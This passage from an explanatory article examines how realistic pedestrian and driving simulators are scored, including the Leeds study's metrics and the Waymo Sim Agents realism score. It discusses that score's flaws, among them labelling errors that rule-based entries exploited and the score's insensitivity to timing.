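The PET distribution might not reveal the problem either, even though PET is negative here when the car goes first. If the model let the car go first in two encounters instead of six, the share of negative values would fall from 18% to 6%, assuming each encounter contributes equally. That difference would account for a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of only 0.12. Counting who went first in the recording and in the simulation would reveal the problem directly.

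### How much weight the numbers can bear

The full model has a large lead, but the order of the other two is uncertain. The researchers give no margins of error for the three scores. If the difference in ADE between two models had a standard deviation of 4 m across encounters, its average over 34 encounters would have a standard error of about 0.7 m. The 1 m gap between the visual and motor models could then easily be due to chance, but chance would be a less likely explanation for the 1.7 m gap between the full and visual models.

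#### A score that favours typical behaviour

A less obvious weakness of Wang, Dogar and Markkula's likelihood score is that a simulator can do well on it by always producing the most common value. The score measures how probable the simulated values are according to the recordings. In the Waymo challenge, Montali and colleagues do the opposite and measure how probable the recorded behaviour is according to the simulator.

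For example, suppose recorded walking speeds follow a bell curve. Simulated pedestrians who all walk at the average speed would score about 0.5 better on that feature than pedestrians whose speeds vary just as people's do. The reversed score is therefore not proper. This advantage is larger than the difference between any two neighbouring models in the table, except the full and motor models.

Simulators that vary too little also get better ADE scores. The researchers note that the full model's rollouts varied less than the visual model's, so part of its lead on both scores may come from this. Missing variation doesn't improve the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, and the full model also had the lowest value of that statistic for all four features they examined most closely: both agents' speeds, the distance between them and PET. The full model's lead is probably real, though it may be smaller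 than it appears in the table.

#### Fitting and testing on the same encounters

The researchers fitted the strength of the human limits using the likelihood score, and three of that score's 12 features are positions. The full model's low ADE is therefore not independent evidence that the fit worked. But the fitting did not match positions moment by moment, as ADE does, and it used two-second pieces, each restarted from the recording. The scores in the table cover whole encounters, so they at least test the models over a longer period than the fitting did.

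The researchers fitted and tested all five simulators on the same encounters. To check for overfitting, they also fitted the simulators to two thirds of the two-second pieces and tested them on the rest, doing this three times. But each encounter supplied three pieces, so if the split was random, about nine in ten test pieces came from an encounter that also supplied a piece for fitting. The researchers report that the simulators ranked exactly as in their main results, but don't say which of the three rankings they mean.

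Overfitting can't explain why behavioural cloning did badly, since it had the most to gain from being tested on its own training data. But a few minutes of behaviour is very little to learn from. The comparison supports building human limits into a model when data are scarce, and the researchers suggest testing behavioural cloning on a larger dataset.

Five rollouts are also too few to judge a single encounter. If the car goes first in 20% of a model's rollouts, there is about a one-in-three chance that it never does so in five rollouts.

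#### One error for two agents

The researchers don't explain in the paper or its appendix how they combined the pedestrian's error with the car's. Suppose the car ends up 10 m from its recorded position and the pedestrian 1 m from hers. The average error is 5.5 m. If the researchers instead treated the pair as a single point, as they do when they plot the pedestrian's distance to the crossing against the car's, the error would be just over 10 m.

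The ranking could change as well, because the visual model's clearest fault is in its pedestrians and the motor model's is in its drivers. Separate errors for pedestrians and drivers would also be easier to interpret, since an error of 2.87 m is modest for a car but large for a pedestrian, who walks only about 8 m in six seconds.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have replicated the study independently. Wang (2026) repeats it in a PhD thesis, *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles*, with the same results, but is more cautious about them. Wang calls the choice of five rollouts a "pragmatic sufficiency judgement" and accepts that the models may partly overfit the data and that the three-way check doesn't establish whether they would work elsewhere.

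The thesis also gives more weight to the choice of training algorithm. In early trials, a different algorithm often made the agents choose the most extreme actions available. The simulated behaviour therefore depends on how the agents learn as well as on the human limits built into them.

Wang, Ebel and colleagues tested a pedestrian model on ten crossing habits. The model is based on the same idea, that people act sensibly within the limits of what they can see and do. In 6,000 simulated crossings, the odds that the pedestrian hesitated rose almost twelvefold with each step from light to medium to heavy traffic. This supports the idea for pedestrians, but it doesn't test the Leeds result, because the driving simulator controlled the cars and they did not give way to pedestrians during training, so the two sides never learned to adjust to each other.

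A stronger test could use existing data. After checking the video, Kalantari and colleagues had 319 interactions from the Belle Isle Road crossing and 243 from an ordinary zebra crossing elsewhere in Leeds. Researchers could fit the models to data from one crossing and test them on data from the other, reporting separate errors for cars and pedestrians and counting how often each went first.

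## Scores that compare distributions instead of positions

Montali and colleagues call simulated agents realistic if they match the distribution of real driving. Their Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge therefore scores a simulator higher the more probable it makes the recorded behaviour. The Leeds study reversed this method.

The challenge cannot calculate that probability directly because entrants submit only rollouts, and a few dozen rollouts are too few to cover all the numbers in a scene. It therefore scores a few features of each agent's behaviour and estimates their probabilities by counting.

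### From 32 rollouts to one number

1. The simulator receives about one second of history and produces 32 rollouts of eight seconds, with ten positions a second.
2. Waymo's software computes the same features for the rollouts and the log. The 2023 version had nine. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration, and the same two for turning), three describe other road users (distance to the nearest object, collisions, time to collision) and two describe the map (distance to the road edge, leaving the road).
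3. For each agent and feature, the software sorts the simulated values into the bins of a histogram. Speed gives about 32 × 80 = 2,560 values per agent. Collisions and leaving the road give one yes or no per rollout.
4. The software looks up what share $q(x_t)$ of the simulated values falls into the same bin as each logged value $x_t$, and averages these shares on a logarithmic scale:

$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(x_t)\right).$$

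5. The realism score is a weighted average of the features' likelihoods, averaged over all scenes. In 2023, collisions and leaving the road each counted twice as much as any other feature.

The score excludes ADE because road users usually have more than one realistic option, and the log records only one. Montali and colleagues pooled the values over time so that agents would not have to act at exactly the logged moments. They gave each agent its own histograms because comparisons of speeds pooled over the whole dataset had shown little sensitivity in their experiments.

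Suppose a logged car stands at a junction for four seconds, then drives at 10 m/s for four more. For simplicity, we ignore acceleration and score only speed.

| Simulated car | Share of time standing | Speed likelihood | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the log | 50% | 0.50 | 0 m |
| Drives for four seconds, then stands | 50% | 0.50 | 20 m |
| Stands throughout in half the rollouts, drives throughout in the others | 50% | 0.50 | 20 m |
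| Waits 6.4 seconds, then drives | 80% | 0.40 | 9 m |
| Never moves | 100% | 0.01 | 10 m |

The car that drives first and then stops gets as good a speed score as the perfect copy, and a better one than the car that only waits too long. The speed score doesn't reflect the first car's fault, though other features might, for instance if it hits somebody at the junction. The last row doesn't fall to zero because the software adds a small constant to every bin.

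### What a perfect copy scores

Montali and colleagues also scored 32 copies of the log, which they call the logged oracle. It scored 0.765 in 2023, with nearly perfect scores for collisions and leaving the road but only 0.561 for speed and 0.329 for acceleration. As in the table, these two scores are low because a driver's changing speed spreads the histogram over several bins, so no bin has a share of 1.

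They treat 0.765 as a practical upper bound, which is consistent with the formula. No histogram gives the logged values a higher average log-likelihood than one with the log's own proportions, so apart from the effects of smoothing, no simulator can score higher than an exact copy of the log. But the copy only replays the log and doesn't react to anyone. A simulator that behaved exactly as people do would sometimes depart from the log and so score lower. How much lower is unknown, because each situation was recorded only once. The gap between a simulator's score and the copy's therefore doesn't measure how far the simulator is from human behaviour.

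The last averaging step causes another problem. The average log-likelihood is a strictly proper score, but the challenge converts each scene's result back into a likelihood before averaging over scenes. Suppose 60% of drivers in some situation stand still for the whole eight seconds and 40% drive, and each scene has one scored car. A faithful simulator has an expected speed likelihood of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a simulator in which every car stands still gets 0.60. ADE has the same fault in the planter example. The fault should be weaker in scenes where the software combines several agents on the logarithmic scale, but the true distribution is no longer guaranteed to score best.

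In practice, varied rollouts still tend to score better. A simulator that repeats one rollout 32 times leaves most bins nearly empty, and the logarithm penalizes every logged value that falls into one of them.

### The 2023 results

| Simulator | Realism score | ADE | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.238 | 7.92 m | 7.92 m |
| Wayformer, one trajectory repeated | 0.425 | 2.50 m | 2.50 m |
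| MTR+++ | 0.470 | 2.13 m | 1.68 m |
| Wayformer, varied trajectories | 0.472 | 2.59 m | 1.69 m |
| Joint-MultiPath++ | 0.489 | 5.31 m | 2.05 m |
| MVTE (winner) | 0.517 | 3.87 m | 1.68 m |
| Logged oracle | 0.765 | 0 m | 0 m |

MTR+++ had the lowest ADE of any simulator, 1.7 m lower than that of the winner, MVTE. But MVTE scored higher than MTR+++ on all nine features, so no choice of weights could have reversed their order. The relative difference was largest for acceleration, where MVTE scored 0.222 and MTR+++ scored 0.107. MTR+++ made a new plan only every two seconds, although the rules required one at every step, and this probably lowered its ADE.

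The two Wayformer rows are the cleanest comparison because they come from the same forecasting model. Montali and colleagues repeated each agent's most likely trajectory 32 times in one version and sampled trajectories according to the model's probabilities in the other. Sampling made ADE slightly worse and realism clearly better, as one would expect if people's behaviour varies.

ADE and the realism score both got worse when the fault was drift. Both Wayformer versions replanned twice a second, but when Montali and colleagues made the repeated version replan ten times a second, its ADE rose from 2.50 m to 6.82 m and its realism score fell from 0.425 to 0.291.

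Montali and colleagues say that simulators with a lower minADE tended to have higher realism scores, whereas ADE showed no such trend. This holds across the ten learned simulators they list, where the rank correlation with realism is −0.89 for minADE and −0.36 for ADE. The ADE correlation could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten simulators are versions of Wayformer, so even the minADE correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Among the five most realistic simulators, the minADE correlation is only −0.1.

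### The score since 2023

The current rules on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page still leave out ADE. The 2025 version of the score added running red lights as a tenth feature and began counting time to collision for vehicles only. Waymo also smoothed its estimates of speed and acceleration and made the shapes it uses to detect collisions more realistic. There is no formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to Waymo's *Challenges* page.

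Because of these changes, scores from different years can't be compared. The 2023 results are on a separate leaderboard, described on Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* page, because Waymo later corrected how it detects collisions and road departures. MVTE scored 0.517 in the contest but 0.645 in the comparison that Peng and colleagues published in 2024, although its ADE differed by at most about a centimetre. *RLFTSim* (2026) rescores older models with the 2025 weights by assuming that they all have a perfect red-light score, which is convenient but probably inflates their results.

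The link with minADE has held up. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, compare their own model, CNeVA, with others on the 2025 version:

| Simulator | Realism score | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.699 | 1.88 m |
| SceneDiffuser | 0.703 | 1.77 m |
| CNeVA | 0.715 | 1.80 m |
| VBD | 0.720 | 1.47 m |
| TrajTok | 0.785 | 1.32 m |
| SMART-R1 | 0.786 | 1.30 m |
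| Logged oracle | 0.833 | 0 m |

Only SceneDiffuser and CNeVA are out of order. Lu and colleagues don't list ordinary ADE, so their table doesn't show whether ADE still fails to track realism.

Even minADE can improve a lot with little effect on the realism score. *ECoSim* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gave a simulator a rough sketch of each logged agent's path. The minADE fell from 1.50 m to 0.26 m, but the realism score rose only from 0.773 to 0.798. With a diffusion-based simulator, a sketch cut minADE by almost two thirds, while the score for interactions fell slightly, from 0.771 to 0.759. Apparently, simulators still have trouble reproducing agents' speeds and interactions even when given their paths.

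Chen and colleagues stopped using the realism score when they made agents do something not in the log, such as turning where the real driver went straight, because the score would have penalised the intended difference. They instead reported collisions, road departures and whether the agent completed the manoeuvre.

### Copies, collisions and labelling errors

The most detailed criticism comes from Cornelisse, who tested the score in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* on artificial agents whose faults were known in advance. The first experiments used scenes with no recorded collisions or road departures. Thirty-two copies of the log scored 0.820, and an agent that moved at random scored more than half as much, 0.454, although its ADE was about 27 m. Most of the lower half of the scale is never used, and the useful range is narrow. In an earlier workshop report, *Human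 behavior modeling in naturalistic driving*, Cornelisse (2025) had already found it hard to tell how much better a score of 0.78 is than 0.76.

Collisions and leaving the road now make up half of the total score, at 25% each, while the four motion features together make up 20%. Cornelisse marked the copies of the log as having collided and left everything else unchanged. One collision in each of the 32 rollouts lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, which is the full 25% given to collisions. Putting many collisions into a single rollout barely changed the score, because it depends only on whether a rollout contains a collision, not on how many there are or how long they last.

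These heavy weights matter more because the labels are unreliable. Cornelisse checked 5,000 randomly chosen scenes and found a collision in 4.2% of the logged trajectories and a road departure in 16.3%. The logged trajectories come from ordinary drives, so the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors.

Cornelisse compared an exact copy of the log with a "superhuman" driver that follows the same trajectories but never collides or leaves the road. The superhuman driver scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. Cornelisse concludes that beyond some point, a higher score mostly reflects errors in the data.

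The direction of this result is right, but the gap between 0.82 and 0.72 probably overstates the size of the problem. The 0.82 comes from the cleaned scenes and the 0.72 from a random sample. If the software averaged likelihoods over all the agents, removing 4.2% and 16.3% of events at a weight of 25% each would lower the score by about 0.05. The rest of the gap must come from the choice of scenes or from how the software combines agents. The copy also contains information about which trajectories have an error, which no real entrant has. Entrants can benefit from labelling errors only to the extent that they can predict them.

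Cornelisse also objects that the score ignores timing. If the log contains one false collision, an agent that collides at every step can score higher than one that never collides. An agent that accelerates too hard early in the scene can score the same as one that does so later, even if only one of them had a pedestrian in front of it.

### Rules that nearly reach the ceiling

Some labelling errors are predictable. In *SHRED*, Fauth, Nguyen and colleagues entered a set of simple rules in the 2025 Waymo Scenario Generation Challenge, a related contest in which the program also has to place the road users. Their cars follow the middle of the lane, keep a safe gap using the Intelligent Driver Model and stop at red lights. Objects off the road never move. The entry came third on the leaderboard. On a sample of 430 scenes, it scored 0.624 and the logged oracle scored 0.692.

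Fauth and colleagues noticed that scenes with more pedestrians had more recorded collisions in the training data. They traced many false collisions between vehicles to sensor noise or to software that detected a pedestrian inside a car. So they added a rule that makes every second pedestrian collide with something in any scene with more than four pedestrians. The overall score rose from 0.616 to 0.624, even though the rule made the simulation less realistic by reproducing errors in the labels.

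Two of their baselines are even more telling, because they involve no simulation at all:

| Source of the histograms | Score |
|---|---|
| Each scene's complete log | 0.692 |
| The first three logged moments of each scene | 0.672 |
| The average of all scenes, used for every scene | 0.633 |
| *SHRED* | 0.624 |

Using the same histograms for every scene, regardless of the road or who is on it, gives a higher score than the rules. Three time steps, which cover less than a third of a second, are enough to come within 0.02 of the ceiling. Much of the score therefore depends on where things are at the start and on what is common to all scenes, and only a small part depends on what people do over the following seconds.

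This applies less to the Sim Agents Challenge, which gives the simulator the starting positions, so nobody gains an advantage by guessing them. It also scores only a selected subset of objects with cleaner tracks, while the sister contest scores every object. But even the 4.2% and 16.3% that Cornelisse found come from such a subset.

### Matching a distribution is not driving well

Defenders of the challenge can answer that it was never meant to reward good driving. Cornelisse acknowledges in a footnote that Waymo presents the task as matching a distribution, not as a test of software that will drive a real car. On that view, a simulated driver that never makes mistakes should lose marks, because real drivers make them.

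Comparing simulated collisions and road departures with recorded ones works well when the recorded ones are real mistakes. Cornelisse proposes treating both as strict constraints, separate from human likeness. That suits a program that will drive a car, but it would be wrong for simulated road users, who need to include drivers looking at their phones. It would make more sense to clean the labels and keep the comparison.

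However, the labelling errors still matter when the goal is to match a distribution. Detecting a pedestrian inside a parked car is a labelling error, not human behaviour, so a simulator that reproduces it is further from that goal. The score can also account for timing, because the distribution includes when a driver brakes relative to a pedestrian's first step as much as how hard the driver brakes.

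A high realism score also doesn't guarantee that simulated agents drive competently. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulator trained on the whole Waymo dataset with agents that learned mostly by driving among copies of themselves, guided by 30 minutes of human driving. The Waymo-trained simulator had the higher realism score, 0.755 against 0.725. But when each system drove among its own copies, 6.1% of the Waymo-trained agents collided, compared with 0.2% of the self-taught ones. This test favours the self-taught agents, because only they had practised with copies. It is still relevant to a developer who fills a street with simulated drivers, since those drivers need to cope with one another.

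Developers have begun to train simulators on the realism score. *RLFTSim* uses it as the reward for fine-tuning. This may well produce better agents, but a higher score is then weaker evidence that they are better, because training can also raise the score by exploiting the missing timing and the noisy labels.

### What an error in metres still adds

Recent papers tend to report displacement error alongside the realism score. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) reports ADE, minADE, and the rates of abnormal events for all moving agents, because the official score covers only some of those agents.

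ADE is in metres, which people can compare with the width of a lane or the length of a car. It uses no weights or bins, so Waymo's revisions left MVTE's ADE practically unchanged while MVTE's realism score moved by 0.13. ADE is also sensitive to timing, which the realism score is designed not to be. In the example of the car at the junction, only ADE penalized the car that drove first and waited afterwards.

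Displacement error is most useful when split into along-path and across-path parts, as Cornelisse and colleagues did for their agents. Without human data, the agents were off by 13.33 m along the path but only 2.39 m across it. They took the right route much too fast, finishing in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for agents guided by human data. Human data reduced the two errors to 5.56 m and 1.27 m. It also improved the realism score from 0.680 to 0.725, but a developer could not have told from that score that the agents had been moving too fast.

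A small change in ADE can also be reassuring when another measure improves. In *Apollo World* (2026), reinforcement learning cut the collision rate of simulated agents from 1.51% to 0.60%, while ADE over four seconds rose from 0.74 m to 0.78 m. Together, these results suggest that the agents learned to avoid each other without straying far from where people drove, although by ADE alone the training made them worse.

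### Tests against players and human raters

Outside traffic, researchers have compared distributions without choosing features such as speed or distance. In *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, Colbert and Saeedi (2022) built a statistical test for video game characters. They cut each player's path into short pieces, shifted every piece to start at the same point, and tested whether the program's pieces and the people's pieces could have come from the same distribution.

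To do this, they repeatedly draw a batch of human pieces and a batch of the program's pieces and measure how different the two batches are. Then they mix all the pieces together and measure the difference between random batches from the mixture. If the program moves like a person, the difference is about the same before and after mixing. At the setting shown below, the result is about 90% when two sources are indistinguishable and close to 0% when they are clearly different.

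| Compared with human players | Result |
|---|---|
| Maze: one human player against the other | 70.1% |
| Maze: agent trained by reinforcement learning | 74.2% |
| Maze: agent that follows a standard pathfinding method | 0.0% |
| Commercial game: one half of the human recordings against the other | 90.5% |
| Commercial game: "hybrid" agent | 19.6% |
| Commercial game: "symbolic" agent | 8.6% |

In the maze, players collected tokens while avoiding enemies. The pathfinding agent and both people collected every token, so success at the task did not show which player was a machine, but the test did. The test also rated the trained agent as closer to the two people combined than they were to each other. With only two people, that result depends as much on how differently they played as on the agent. The order also sometimes reversed when the test used longer pieces of path.

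In an earlier study by Devlin and colleagues, 60 people assessed recordings from the same commercial game. They could tell human players from programs, and when they compared the two programs directly, they judged the hybrid agent more human-like 78% of the time. Colbert and Saeedi's test also ranks the hybrid agent as more human-like, whatever the length of the pieces.

That is encouraging but weak evidence, since random guessing would order two agents correctly half the time. The percentages also depend heavily on the settings. A stricter setting lowers the hybrid agent's score from 19.6% to 1.7%. Colbert and Saeedi deliberately weakened the test because the standard version gave almost zero for nearly everything and so could not rank agents. Shifting every piece to a common starting point also removes its surroundings, so a sharp turn away from an enemy looks the same as a sharp turn for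 no reason. That would be a serious gap in a test of pedestrians and drivers.

Human raters see the surroundings, and they need no bins or weights. But a rater who watches one clip can only judge whether it looks plausible. If real pedestrians split evenly around a planter and 90% of simulated ones pass it on the left, each clip will still look plausible. The existing ratings also don't favour comparing distributions over comparing positions. Hong and colleagues' twenty raters ranked four crowd simulators in the same order as ADE did. Colbert and Saeedi compared only two agents, so their study could show slightly less agreement.
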